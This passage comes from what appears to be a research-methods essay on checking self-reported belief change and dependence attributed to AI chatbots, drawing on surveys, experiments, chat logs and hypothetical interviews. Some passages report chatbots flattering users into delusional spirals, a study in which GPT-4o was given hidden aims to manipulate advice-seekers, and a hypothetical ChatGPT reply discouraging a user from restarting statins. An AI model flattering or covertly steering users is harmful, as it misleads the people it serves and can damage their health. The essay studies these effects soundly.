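**reported loneliness = actual loneliness + openness**

Here "openness" is a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers to such questions. Suppose actual friendship, actual loneliness and openness are unrelated to one another, with variances (a measure of how much people differ) of 4, 4 and 1. The two answers will then have a correlation of 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.2, even though actual AI friendship and loneliness are unrelated.

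Distress can have a similar effect. The article in Flux mentions evidence that distressed people are worse at estimating their use of technology. If they tend to overestimate it, people who report heavy use will be more distressed on average, even if logged use is unrelated to distress.

Fang and colleagues compared loneliness scores with logged minutes of use, so a habit of giving high answers could not have produced their result. This makes it more likely that heavy use and loneliness really go together, but participants' circumstances could still explain both.

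### When the feeling is the evidence

A person's complaint about dependence can be accurate even if their estimate of hours is wrong, though people who distrust self-reports sometimes dismiss the complaint because of that error. Suppose a man tells his doctor that he spends six hours a day with a chatbot and panics when it is unavailable, but his log shows two hours. He was wrong about the time, but the log gives no reason to think he made up the panic, which is still part of what the doctor needs to treat.

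The weak match between logs and questionnaires about problematic use supports this reply as much as it counts against the questionnaires. A scale meant to measure loss of control shouldn't closely follow hours of use. Fang and colleagues mention research on video games in which heavily involved players did better than lonely people who played more casually. A questionnaire that labelled everyone with long hours as dependent would match the logs very well but miss the casual players who were struggling.

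Feelings are weaker evidence about what a person can do. A user may feel she has lost control and yet be able to stop quite easily, or feel in control without ever having tried to stop. Since a chatbot is nearly always available, many users have had little chance to find out whether they would miss it. Phang and colleagues' survey touched on this by asking users how they would feel if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed, and power users reported slightly more distress than others.

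A more direct test is to take the chatbot away. METR asked workers how much they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary. The question was hypothetical, and METR suggests that future surveys actually remove some people's access for a month. Researchers could then see whether people's work suffered and whether they got around the ban, but would still have to ask them whether they had missed the chatbot's help or its companionship.

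## How should researchers ask about a change of belief?

Even researchers with logs and test results have to ask people what they believe, and a poorly worded question can suggest a change that never happened. Graham and Coppock use the term "change format" for questions that ask people how news changed their support, like the one about Roy Moore. People may instead answer a different question, such as how much they support him now, which Graham and Coppock call "response substitution." Similarly, a diner who hated the food may call the service terrible if a survey asks only about the service, because he has nowhere else to complain.

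Graham and Coppock tested this explanation by giving some people a separate question in which to express their opinion. This randomly chosen group rated their present view before saying whether the information had changed it. The share reporting any change was 10 percentage points lower in this group than among people who answered the change question straight away. Stating their view first seems to have removed some, but not all, of the false reports of change. In *Are Trump's Indictments Rallying His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2023) report that the change format also produced strongly partisan answers and implausibly large effects after Donald Trump's federal indictment over classified documents.

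### Asking for two opinions

Graham and Coppock's alternative, the counterfactual format, has two steps. The researcher reminds people of the information and asks for their current view, then asks what their view would be if they didn't know it. The researcher does the subtraction:

**estimated effect = current view − the view the person thinks they would hold without the information**

In symbols, this is Y(1) − Ỹ(0), where the tilde marks a guess. It matches Holland's definition of an effect, except that the person's guess replaces Y(0), which nobody can observe.

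In late 2019, 4,034 Americans rated their support for impeaching Trump from 1 to 7. They then imagined not knowing that he had withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family, and rated their support again. About 72% gave the same answer twice, and the average difference was only 0.16 points.

A researcher could ask the woman from the moon-landing example how confident she is now that astronauts landed there, and how confident she would be now if she had never discussed it with ChatGPT. If she answers 85 and 60, her estimate of ChatGPT's effect is 25 points.

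### How well do the guesses match experiments?

Graham and Coppock checked both formats with ten pieces of information that most people probably hadn't heard. They chose at random who saw each piece before giving an opinion, so the difference between the groups' first answers estimated the average effect without anyone having to guess. Each group then imagined being in the other group's position.

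One item concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. People rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to support him.

| Party | Answers to the change question | Effect by the counterfactual format | Effect in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% "less likely" | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| Republicans | 24% "less likely", 57% "no change" | −1.07 | −2.01 |

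In the experiment, Cornish lost support among Republicans, but answers to the change question suggested that he lost it mostly among Democrats. Democrats probably had little support to withdraw. Answers to the counterfactual question correctly showed that Republicans moved more, but they showed only about half the Republican drop and a drop among Democrats that the experiment did not find.

The change format gave the opposite direction of effect from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons (ten items for each of two parties), which is no better than chance. The counterfactual format gave the opposite direction in three. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper, shows that in two of those three, neither estimate clearly differed from zero. Some of the experimental effects were so small that they could have had the wrong sign by chance, so a few of the 12 mismatches may not be respondents'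 errors.

The counterfactual format still gave a significantly different answer from the experiment in 6 of the 20 comparisons. Eight of the ten items came from a survey of only 417 people, which could detect only large errors, so it may have missed smaller ones.

### When "without it" becomes "before it"

The counterfactual question is harder to answer when the influence lasted a long time. Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, asked 81 graduate students to rate their research skills. About half, chosen at random, rated the skills they had before joining their institution, and the rest rated the skills they would have now if they had never joined. The average ratings were almost identical, at 3.17 and 3.10 out of 7, although the students had been in their programmes for an average of about two and a half years.

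Lam and Valencia suggest that students could not imagine the alternative and instead reported where they had started. But the students may have been right, since people who don't go to graduate school may not learn much about research. With about 40 students in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

If the woman in the moon-landing example makes this mistake, she will give her January rating of 20 as the view she would hold now without ChatGPT. She will then estimate ChatGPT's effect as 65 points instead of 25, because she has forgotten that the documentary would have changed her mind too.

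People judge how their beliefs changed more accurately when the influence is brief. *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* (Mueller and Gaus, 2018) reports 40 small trials of a seven-minute video about organ donation. Viewers guessed what they would have thought or known without the video, and on average these guesses gave nearly the same estimate of its effect as a randomised control group did. Asking about current and counterfactual views together or far apart made no detectable difference. But little else could have changed viewers' minds in seven minutes, so they would have been about right if they had just reported their earlier view. The counterfactual question is therefore better suited to a single conversation with a chatbot than to six months of use.

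In *Measuring the Effects of Campaign Events*, Walker and three co-authors found another problem by repeatedly interviewing the same American voters before and after Trump's criminal conviction in New York in May 2024. Afterwards, about 60% of his existing supporters said the verdict made them much more likely to vote for him. Before the verdict, about 10% of his supporters had said they would vote for him if he was acquitted but not if convicted. But the verdict had almost no effect on his support, and even those 10% were no more likely to abandon him after it than just before. They had been weak supporters for months, so their answers to the counterfactual questions may also have expressed how strongly they supported him.

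These voters were predicting their reaction to a future event, which may be harder than looking back on a conversation. Still, the result supports Graham and Coppock's own advice to treat the answers as people's beliefs about what affected them, not as measurements of the effect.

### When people come to understand the scale differently

Comparing ratings from before and after an experience also has a weakness, because the experience may change how people use the scale. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that this can mislead researchers even in a randomised experiment, because the people who had the experience would judge themselves by a new standard while the control group still used the old one.

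Suppose a man rates how carefully he checks claims at 8 out of 10. A chatbot then teaches him to trace a claim to its source, and he realises that he had hardly been checking anything. He now checks more than before, but rates himself 6. The lower rating makes it seem that the chatbot made him more careless. UW–Madison Division of Extension (2021) similarly warns that educational programmes can seem to have done harm. If the man re-rates his earlier habits by his new standard, he might give them a 3, and the rise from 3 to 6 would correctly show an improvement.

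When a person looks back and rates his earlier position, that rating is more informative than the one he gave at the time, because he now understands what he is rating. An interviewer can listen for signs that his standard has changed. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure* quotes one such remark by a patient using complementary medicine: "I never knew that I could feel like this". Nakonezny and Rodgers found that explicitly worded points on a scale helped reduce the effect of changing standards.

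A lower rating of the past can also come from poor memory. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, separated the two explanations by asking 101 older hospital patients two questions at discharge, typically more than a month after admission. Patients rated how healthy they now thought they had been on admission, and tried to recall the rating they had given at the time.

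| What patients rated | Average, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Health on admission, rated at the time | 63.2 |
| Health on admission, judged again at discharge | 45.7 |
| The rating they thought they had given on admission | 47.5 |
| Health at discharge | 72.5 |

At discharge, patients rated their earlier health 17.5 points lower than they had at the time. Memory error accounts for 15.7 of those points, because they also misremembered their original rating by that much. A change in their standards could explain only the remaining 1.8 points. However, patients tried to recall their original rating immediately after judging their earlier health again, so some may have repeated the rating they had just given.

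A change of standard is a bigger problem than recall error when people rate a quality they have since learned to judge, such as their open-mindedness or their dependence on a chatbot. Recall error matters more when the question concerns a definite claim, when a lot of time has passed, or when people have a strong reason to see their past differently. For example, "Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969" means much the same before and after a conversation about it. Someone may now think his old confidence was foolish, but he was still confident, so his original rating is better evidence of what he believed than his later recollection.

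Distress may make recall less accurate. In *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients*, patients with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress tended to remember their earlier health as worse than they had rated it, although the link was weak. People recovering from a delusional spiral might make the same error. Researchers can ask them both of McPhail and Haines's questions, "How dependent were you in March, as you see it now?" and "What would you have said about it in March?"

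### What should an interviewer ask first?

The interviewer should ask for the person's current view before hearing how it changed. In Graham and Coppock's test, this order reduced false reports of change in a survey, and it may also help in an interview. Explaining a belief can strengthen it, as it did when Swedish participants argued for answers they had never given. So a person who first spends an hour explaining how a chatbot misled her may then give a different view from the one she arrived with.

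Interviewers should next ask about events the person can date, before asking her to explain why her belief changed. They can ask when she first raised the subject with the chatbot, whom she told that week and what she did differently. Once she has said that the chatbot drew her in, she may choose events that fit that explanation, as converts do.

Giving people a date does not ensure that they remember the right period. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, interviewed 24 cancer patients before and after radiotherapy. At the second interview, typically about six weeks later, they reminded patients of the day and time of the first one and asked them to think aloud about the week before it. Only 60 of 162 answers matched the original ones in both the period and the description of how the patient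 had been. One man instead described his social life before his cancer diagnosis. The reminders may have helped, as the study had no group without them for comparison, but they were not enough. An interviewer should check which weeks the person has in mind.

Researchers should ask "What persuaded you?" only after the person has said whether her view changed, became firmer or stayed the same. The question assumes a change, as did the version that Costello and his colleagues put to everyone whose rating had fallen. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalised AI scenarios about policy risks, counts remarks such as "it just reinforced what I believed" separately from a change of view. It leaves a remark out of that separate category if the person described the earlier belief as vague or weak. An interviewer who hears such a remark can ask how sure the person was before. The evidence for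 delaying the question is indirect, because Graham and Coppock tested survey questions, not interviews.

The interviewer should also ask about other influences in the same period, because people who forget them may credit the chatbot with everything that changed. Asking what the person was reading, watching and worrying about is better than asking what else influenced her, since people often don't recognise an influence. These questions should come before the counterfactual one, so she has the other events in mind when she imagines those weeks without the chatbot. Researchers could test this order by asking a random half of an experiment's participants about other influences first, then checking which half's guesses came closer to the control group's results.

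### Showing people their own chat logs

Reading a chat log can remind people of things they have forgotten. McPhail and Haines illustrate this with an invented conversation between a doctor and a patient who thinks he rated his health 6 out of 10 six months ago. The doctor's file shows that he said 3, and her notes mention how anxious he was. The patient then remembers the anxiety, which he had forgotten. Because the conversation is invented, it isn't evidence of how often records help people remember.

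The same example also shows the risk. After hearing the notes, the patient asks whether the doctor is saying that he is better now, so he has started to look to her for an interpretation. Similarly, a man who rereads his chatbot's flattery may feel alarmed for the first time and believe he felt that way in March. He may also mistake facts he learns from the log for memories.

Interviewers should record the person's unaided account before showing any excerpts from the chats, and keep it separate from the account given afterward. They should choose excerpts by a rule set in advance, such as the first message about the belief and several random ones, because showing only the most dramatic messages will suggest a dramatic story. For each excerpt, they can ask first what the person remembers about that day, and only later what he thinks of the message now.

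To find out whether logs improve memory, researchers could ask people to rate their beliefs at the start of a study and, months later, show a random half of them excerpts from their logs. If the excerpts helped, that half would recall their original ratings more accurately than the others. People recovering from a delusion may find rereading their logs upsetting or be drawn back into the belief, so they should be free to refuse.

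### One interview, two versions

Suppose Daniel spent March discussing his theory of free energy with a chatbot and has since given up the theory. In the first version of the interview, the interviewer assumes that the chatbot caused his belief.

| Leading question | Daniel's answer |
|---|---|
| When did the chatbot start to draw you in? | "In March, I suppose. It kept saying I was on to something." |
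| What did it do to convince you? | "It flattered me." |
| So you were fine before that? | "Yes, completely normal." |

In the improved version, the interviewer begins by asking Daniel what he thinks now. He no longer believes the theory, so the interviewer asks the counterfactual question about the end of March.

| Improved question | Daniel's answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that your theory is right, from 0 to 100? | "About 5." |
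| When did you first tell anyone about it? | "I emailed my brother at New Year. I hadn't used the chatbot yet." |
| What else was happening in March? | "I'd just lost my job, and I watched physics videos most nights." |
| Between New Year and the end of March, did you become more sure, less sure or neither? | "More sure. At New Year it was only a hunch." |
| How sure were you by the end of March? | "About 90." |
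| How sure would you have been by then without the chatbot? | "Maybe 40. I'd still have had the videos." |
| What do you think made the difference? | "Whenever I had a doubt, it had an answer." |

Daniel could be equally sincere in both versions. In the second, his estimate that the chatbot raised his confidence by 50 points is still a guess based on his memory of March. But he also mentions an email showing that the idea came before the chatbot, and a researcher could ask to see it.

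## Which independent evidence should accompany an account?

Daniel's email to his brother is better evidence than his memories of New Year because he wrote it before he used the chatbot. The email is corroboration, which means support for an account that doesn't rest on the memory of the person giving it. Each kind of corroboration is useful for checking only some of a person's claims, so it helps to separate the claims before looking for evidence.

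| Claim | Evidence that can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "I used to believe something else" | A baseline rating, or something the person wrote at the time | Few people have a baseline, and people don't always write what they think |
| "I discussed it with an AI" | The chat log | People delete chats and choose which ones to share |
| "The AI changed my mind" | A randomised control group | It shows the average effect, not the effect on one person |
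| "I became a different person" | Relatives and colleagues | They see behaviour, not beliefs, and may repeat what the person told them |
| "It happened in March" | Short surveys repeated every week or so | They have to begin before the change |
| "I acted on it" | Records of what the person did | People do the same thing for different reasons |
| "It has lasted" | Later follow-ups | Many participants drop out |

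### Records of an earlier belief

The best check on what someone says they used to believe is a rating they gave at the time, in answer to the same question a researcher asks now. People seldom have one unless they were in a study. Most rely on old emails, posts or diaries, which usually show which side someone was on but not how sure they were. People also adjust what they write to suit their readers. A man who mocks vaccine sceptics in messages to his colleagues may privately share some of the sceptics' doubts.

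People who choose which messages to hand over will probably choose the ones that fit their story. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking for every message from a certain period that mentions the topic of the belief, such as vaccines.

Asking for a baseline could itself change a belief by making people think about the subject. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a University of Waterloo psychology thesis, checked for this in an experiment on opinions about whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. The control group rated the idea, wrote a paragraph explaining their view and rated it again a few minutes later. Their average rating hardly moved, so on this topic at least, rating the idea and writing about it did not change opinions much.

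### What a control group adds

In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points among people who heard the AI's counterarguments and by 1.4 points in the control group. The control group makes it possible to estimate how much of the fall had other causes. For example, both groups had just written out their evidence, which may have made some participants notice how thin it was. Everything other than the counterarguments explains only about a tenth of the fall.

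Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can become different if more people leave one than the other. In this experiment, 18 of the 354 people who began the debunking conversation left before giving a second rating, compared with 5 of 208 in the control group. If the AI had annoyed those 18 people into leaving, the remaining participants would make it look more persuasive than it was. Costello and his colleagues therefore assumed that everyone who left had kept the same belief, and the estimated effect was still 12.5 points. Even if all 18 had gone from 50, the lowest starting rating the researchers accepted, to complete certainty in their theory, belief in the debunking group would have fallen by about 11 points on average.

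A control group is also useful when people say directly that an AI changed their views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, such as changes to taxes or voting rules, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. Their answers moved by roughly one point in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10. Opinions moved more than in the control group, so the policy conversations had an effect, but this doesn't show that the 44% were the people affected.

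The same experiment gives a reason to doubt accounts that attribute persuasion to a chatbot's manner. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures of how accurate, compelling or enjoyable it was, yet Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference in how the six models affected opinions. A user who says a chatbot persuaded her because it was pleasant to talk to may therefore be wrong about the cause, even if the conversation was pleasant.

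Experiments usually test one short conversation, so their results may not apply to someone who has used a chatbot every night for six months. To study delusional spirals, researchers can compare harmed users with unharmed ones, as Heirich compared converts with non-converts. But the two groups may differ in ways nobody measured. A company could get stronger evidence by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users and counting how many in each half later show signs of delusion.

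### What a chat log can and can't confirm

A chat log can show whether someone discussed a subject with an AI, and when. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the history that users can request from ChatGPT includes both sides of each conversation, the time of each message and the model that replied. If a user blames a particular version of ChatGPT, a researcher can use this history to check whether he was using it.

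A log may be missing the conversations that matter most. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 46% of participants who were asked about the button for deleting a conversation said they had used it to remove emotionally sensitive chats. This figure is also self-reported, so it is approximate. A user may also share only the messages that support his account. Asking for the complete history prevents this but doesn't recover deleted chats. A two-week gap in the log could mean that he deleted some chats or that he was on holiday.

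People who agree to share their logs also differ from people who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared users who donated their chats from Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, with users who did not. Donors tended to be single, to have used the service for longer and to disclose more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, as were those who used the service more intensely. A collection of donated logs could therefore make users seem unhappier than they are, while leaving out some of the heaviest users. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but could not correct for differences they had not measured.

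These losses add up when a study has several stages. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) recontacted 767 people who had finished an earlier study and donated their ChatGPT histories. The earlier study had begun with 2,884 regular ChatGPT users. The second request produced 425 histories, equal to about 15% of those 2,884 users. A study that interviewed users about changes in their beliefs and compared the answers with their logs would probably face similar losses.

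Removing names from a log doesn't make it anonymous. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, software removed names and email addresses on each participant's own device before upload. The researchers still decided not to publish the conversations, because the combination of events a participant had mentioned over several years could identify them. Chats also contain private details about relatives and friends, who never agreed to take part.

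Researchers can protect people further by keeping no record of who donated which history. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) did this, and had to warn participants that they could not have their histories deleted later. But to compare people's accounts with their logs, researchers must know which log belongs to whom, so they have to protect participants in other ways, for example by letting only one or two people read the full text.

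### Why transcripts need interpreting

Even a complete transcript doesn't show how much a person's beliefs changed. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how well AI models could estimate this change. They had 1,035 people in the US and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the AI had a hidden aim, such as encouraging the person to spend more. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then had four AI models predict each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

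The correlation between predicted and real changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. At 0.46, the predictions account for about a fifth of the differences between people. The best model's typical error was 20 points, while predicting the average change for everyone, without using the transcripts, would have given a typical error of about 22. Giving the models information about participants' personalities and backgrounds did not consistently improve their predictions.

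Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasiveness in a conversation. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the highest correlation was only 0.14. A reader's impression that a chatbot's messages are manipulative is therefore poor evidence that the messages changed the user's mind, even if the reader is right about the manipulation.

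Newer models, or people who know the user well, might make better predictions. No reader could predict all of the changes, because some are random differences between one rating and the next. But a lawyer or journalist who has only a transcript has less information than these models, which were also given each person's starting belief.

Reading transcripts can also reveal reactions that ratings don't capture. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe rereading conversations with "DebunkBot", the AI from Costello and his colleagues' 2024 experiments. Some people who weren't persuaded just said so, while others were furious. "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," one wrote. Another told the AI, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."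 If both people's ratings stayed the same, a before-and-after comparison would show no change for either of them, the same result as for someone who was merely bored.

Wardle and her co-authors worry that such conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs, or made them distrust AI in general. The quotations show anger, but they can't show either effect. A second rating of the conspiracy theory could reveal a stronger belief, unless the person had already rated it at 100. Researchers would have to ask about trust in AI before and after the conversation to find out whether distrust had grown.

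The rereading also shows how easily a transcript can mislead someone looking for a cause. Wardle and colleagues noticed that DebunkBot often used the techniques of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that relies on open questions, affirmation and careful listening. In the later experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI told to inform people rather than persuade them made far less effort to build rapport and reduced belief about as much. Without those experiments, a reader could reasonably have concluded from the transcripts that DebunkBot worked because of its counselling techniques.

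### Asking other people, and asking often

Relatives and colleagues can say whether someone stopped sleeping, missed work or talked about nothing but the chatbot. They may notice a change that someone denies. But they can't see a belief the person keeps private, and they reinterpret the past just as the person does. After a husband hears that a chatbot caused his wife's breakdown, he may remember her earlier phone use as a warning sign.

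An interviewer should speak to relatives separately and start by asking what they saw. Texts they sent at the time, such as a sister's message that "She hasn't slept since Tuesday", are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's later memory. Researchers need the user's permission before making these enquiries, because even asking an employer about someone's delusion could lead to that person losing their job.

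When the order of events is in dispute, a short weekly survey is the most useful evidence. Suppose a man says a chatbot persuaded him in April that his neighbours were spying on him. His weekly ratings of this belief for February and March are 5, 5, 30, 60, 65, 65, 70 and 70, and he first mentioned the neighbours to the chatbot in the seventh week. Most of the increase came before that conversation, so the chatbot didn't start the belief, though it may have helped to keep it going. If the increase had come afterwards, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause, but so would anything else that happened in the same week.

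Weekly surveys work only if they start before the belief changes, which means recruiting many people whose beliefs will never change. People may also grow tired of answering, or remember last week's answer and repeat it. Asking someone every week whether his neighbours are spying on him might make him think about it more. Placing the question among several unrelated ones can reduce that risk.

### Does the change affect what people do?

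People can change their minds without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments that measured both attitudes and behaviour among nearly 15,000 British adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to support a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. These participants were more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

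The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. With only 15 versions in the first experiment and 8 in the second, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. These correlations also compare versions of the AI, not people, so people whose attitudes changed may still have been more likely to sign than others.

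Participants' own reports had the same limit. The versions of the AI that people said they had learned more from also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. But the correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. A company that chose between chatbots by asking users how much they had learned would find out very little about which one affected what they did.

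The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. A woman who has always wanted to protect trees might sign a petition only because an AI encouraged her to. She could truthfully say that the AI hadn't changed her mind, and a researcher who asked only about her beliefs would miss its influence.

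Signing a petition during a paid study takes little effort or sacrifice, so these results may not extend to quitting a job or refusing a vaccine. Behaviour can also have more than one explanation. If a man cancels his vaccination appointment after talking to a chatbot, the clinic's records can confirm when he cancelled, but he may have done so because he had a cold.

### Does the change last?

Sheen followed people's opinions on kidney sales for 18 weeks, longer than most researchers do. In the experiment, 632 Americans either wrote about their own view or talked with GPT-3.5, which argued that such sales should be legal. They rated the idea from 1 to 9 before the task, straight after it, and 1, 7 and 18 weeks later.

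At 18 weeks, the average rating among people who had talked to the AI was 4.27, up from 3.95 at the start, while the control group's average had gone from 3.61 to 3.57. The difference between these changes was about a third of a point. Sheen's own comparison of the groups found a clear difference immediately after the conversation and a week later, but could not distinguish it from zero at either 7 or 18 weeks. Sheen concludes that the change lasted, because the AI group's increase was statistically significant and the control group's change was not. But showing that the AI caused a lasting change requires the AI group's increase to be clearly larger than the control group's change.

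Nearly half the participants had dropped out by the end, leaving 350. That made a small lasting effect harder to detect, so the results don't show that the effect had disappeared either. Sheen noticed that people who already favoured kidney sales seemed more likely to drop out, and thinks this made the effect look smaller because the AI had less room to persuade them. If so, the result describes people who were more opposed at the start than the original group.

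Some changes in belief may last for months. Costello and colleagues report that the fall in conspiracy belief in their 2024 experiments was much the same two months later. Averages like this can't show whether one person's change lasted, so a researcher who wants to know should ask that person again. A different answer later doesn't make the first one false, since someone who said in May that a chatbot had changed her mind may have been right even if she had changed it back by October.

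A vivid memory of the conversation is a poor substitute for a follow-up. In a second experiment on kidney sales and free trade, Sheen asked people a week later how vividly they remembered talking to the AI. Those with more vivid memories had changed their opinions slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered the AI's arguments had no detectable relation to how much their opinions had changed. Someone's ability to describe the conversation in detail is therefore not a good reason to trust their account more.

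### How many people in a survey really changed?

Researchers can't collect all this evidence for everyone who answers a survey, but they can correct the overall result if they know how often people report a change accurately.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 20% have changed their minds about something. Of these, 40% say they changed their minds, and 10% of the rest wrongly say the same.

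| | Say they changed | Say they didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Did not change | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

In the survey, 16% of users report a change, close to the true 20%. But only half of those reports are right, and 120 of the 200 users who changed deny it.

To correct the 16%, researchers need a validation sample, which is a smaller random group whose beliefs they rated before and after. Suppose it contains 200 people. The ratings show that 40 changed, of whom 16 say so, and that 160 did not, of whom 16 say they did. This gives the two rates, 40% and 10%. The researchers can then use this formula:

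**share who changed = (share who report a change − false-report rate) ÷ (correct-report rate − false-report rate)**

Here the estimated share of people who changed is (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.20. The validation sample has to include people who say they didn't change. If researchers checked only the 160 who reported a change, they would find that half were right but miss the 120 who had changed and denied it.

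In this example, 40 of the 200 people in the validation sample changed their beliefs, so the 20% rate is already known without the formula. The formula is most useful when a much larger survey, or a later one, has no baselines. It works there only if people misreport at the same rates as in the validation sample. Members of a support group, for example, may be much more inclined to report a change than ordinary users.

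Small errors in the rates also affect the estimate. If the false-report rate were 13%, the same survey result would mean that only 11% of users had changed. And when real change is rare, most reports of it will be wrong. If 2% of users had changed and people misreported at the original rates, 10.6% would report a change, but only about one in 13 of those reports would be correct.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a change, such as a movement of at least 10 points. The formula estimates how many people changed for any reason, so researchers would need a control group to find out how many changed because of AI.

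### One account, checked claim by claim

Helen, a hypothetical retired teacher, tells a newspaper in March, "I trusted my statins completely until last October, when ChatGPT persuaded me they were harming me. So I stopped taking them." (Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol.) With her permission, a researcher collects her emails, pharmacy records and ChatGPT history, and talks to her husband separately.

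| Helen's claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| She used to trust statins | In June she emailed her sister that they were "the best thing I ever did" | Well supported, though she was urging her sister to take them and may have exaggerated |
| She now thinks they are harmful | She says so, and has collected none since August | Well supported |
| She discussed them with ChatGPT | The log has 40 messages about statins, beginning on 9 October | Confirmed, but she deleted some earlier chats about her health |
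| Her mind changed in October | Her husband says she had leg pain in August and began skipping tablets | Doubtful |
| ChatGPT persuaded her to stop | She let her prescription run out in early September | Doubtful, unless the deleted chats were about statins |

The log also contains an exchange from 9 October that Helen didn't mention. She wrote that the pain had gone and she was thinking of starting the tablets again. ChatGPT told her that her body had "given its answer", and she replied that she would stay off them. This suggests that ChatGPT may have kept her from going back to the drug, even if it didn't persuade her to stop.

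That is still a claim about what she would have done otherwise. It would be more plausible if an experiment had found that people who discussed statins with the same chatbot became less willing to take them than a control group did. But Helen might have stayed off the tablets anyway for fear that the pain would return. Her husband doesn't remember her talking about restarting them, so the log is the only evidence that she considered it.

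The researcher asks Helen about the deleted chats. She thinks she removed them in September but can't remember what they were about. If she had asked ChatGPT about her leg pain in August and it had attributed it to the statins, her original account would be much more believable. Her husband might have a screenshot from that month, or she might have forwarded a reply to her sister.
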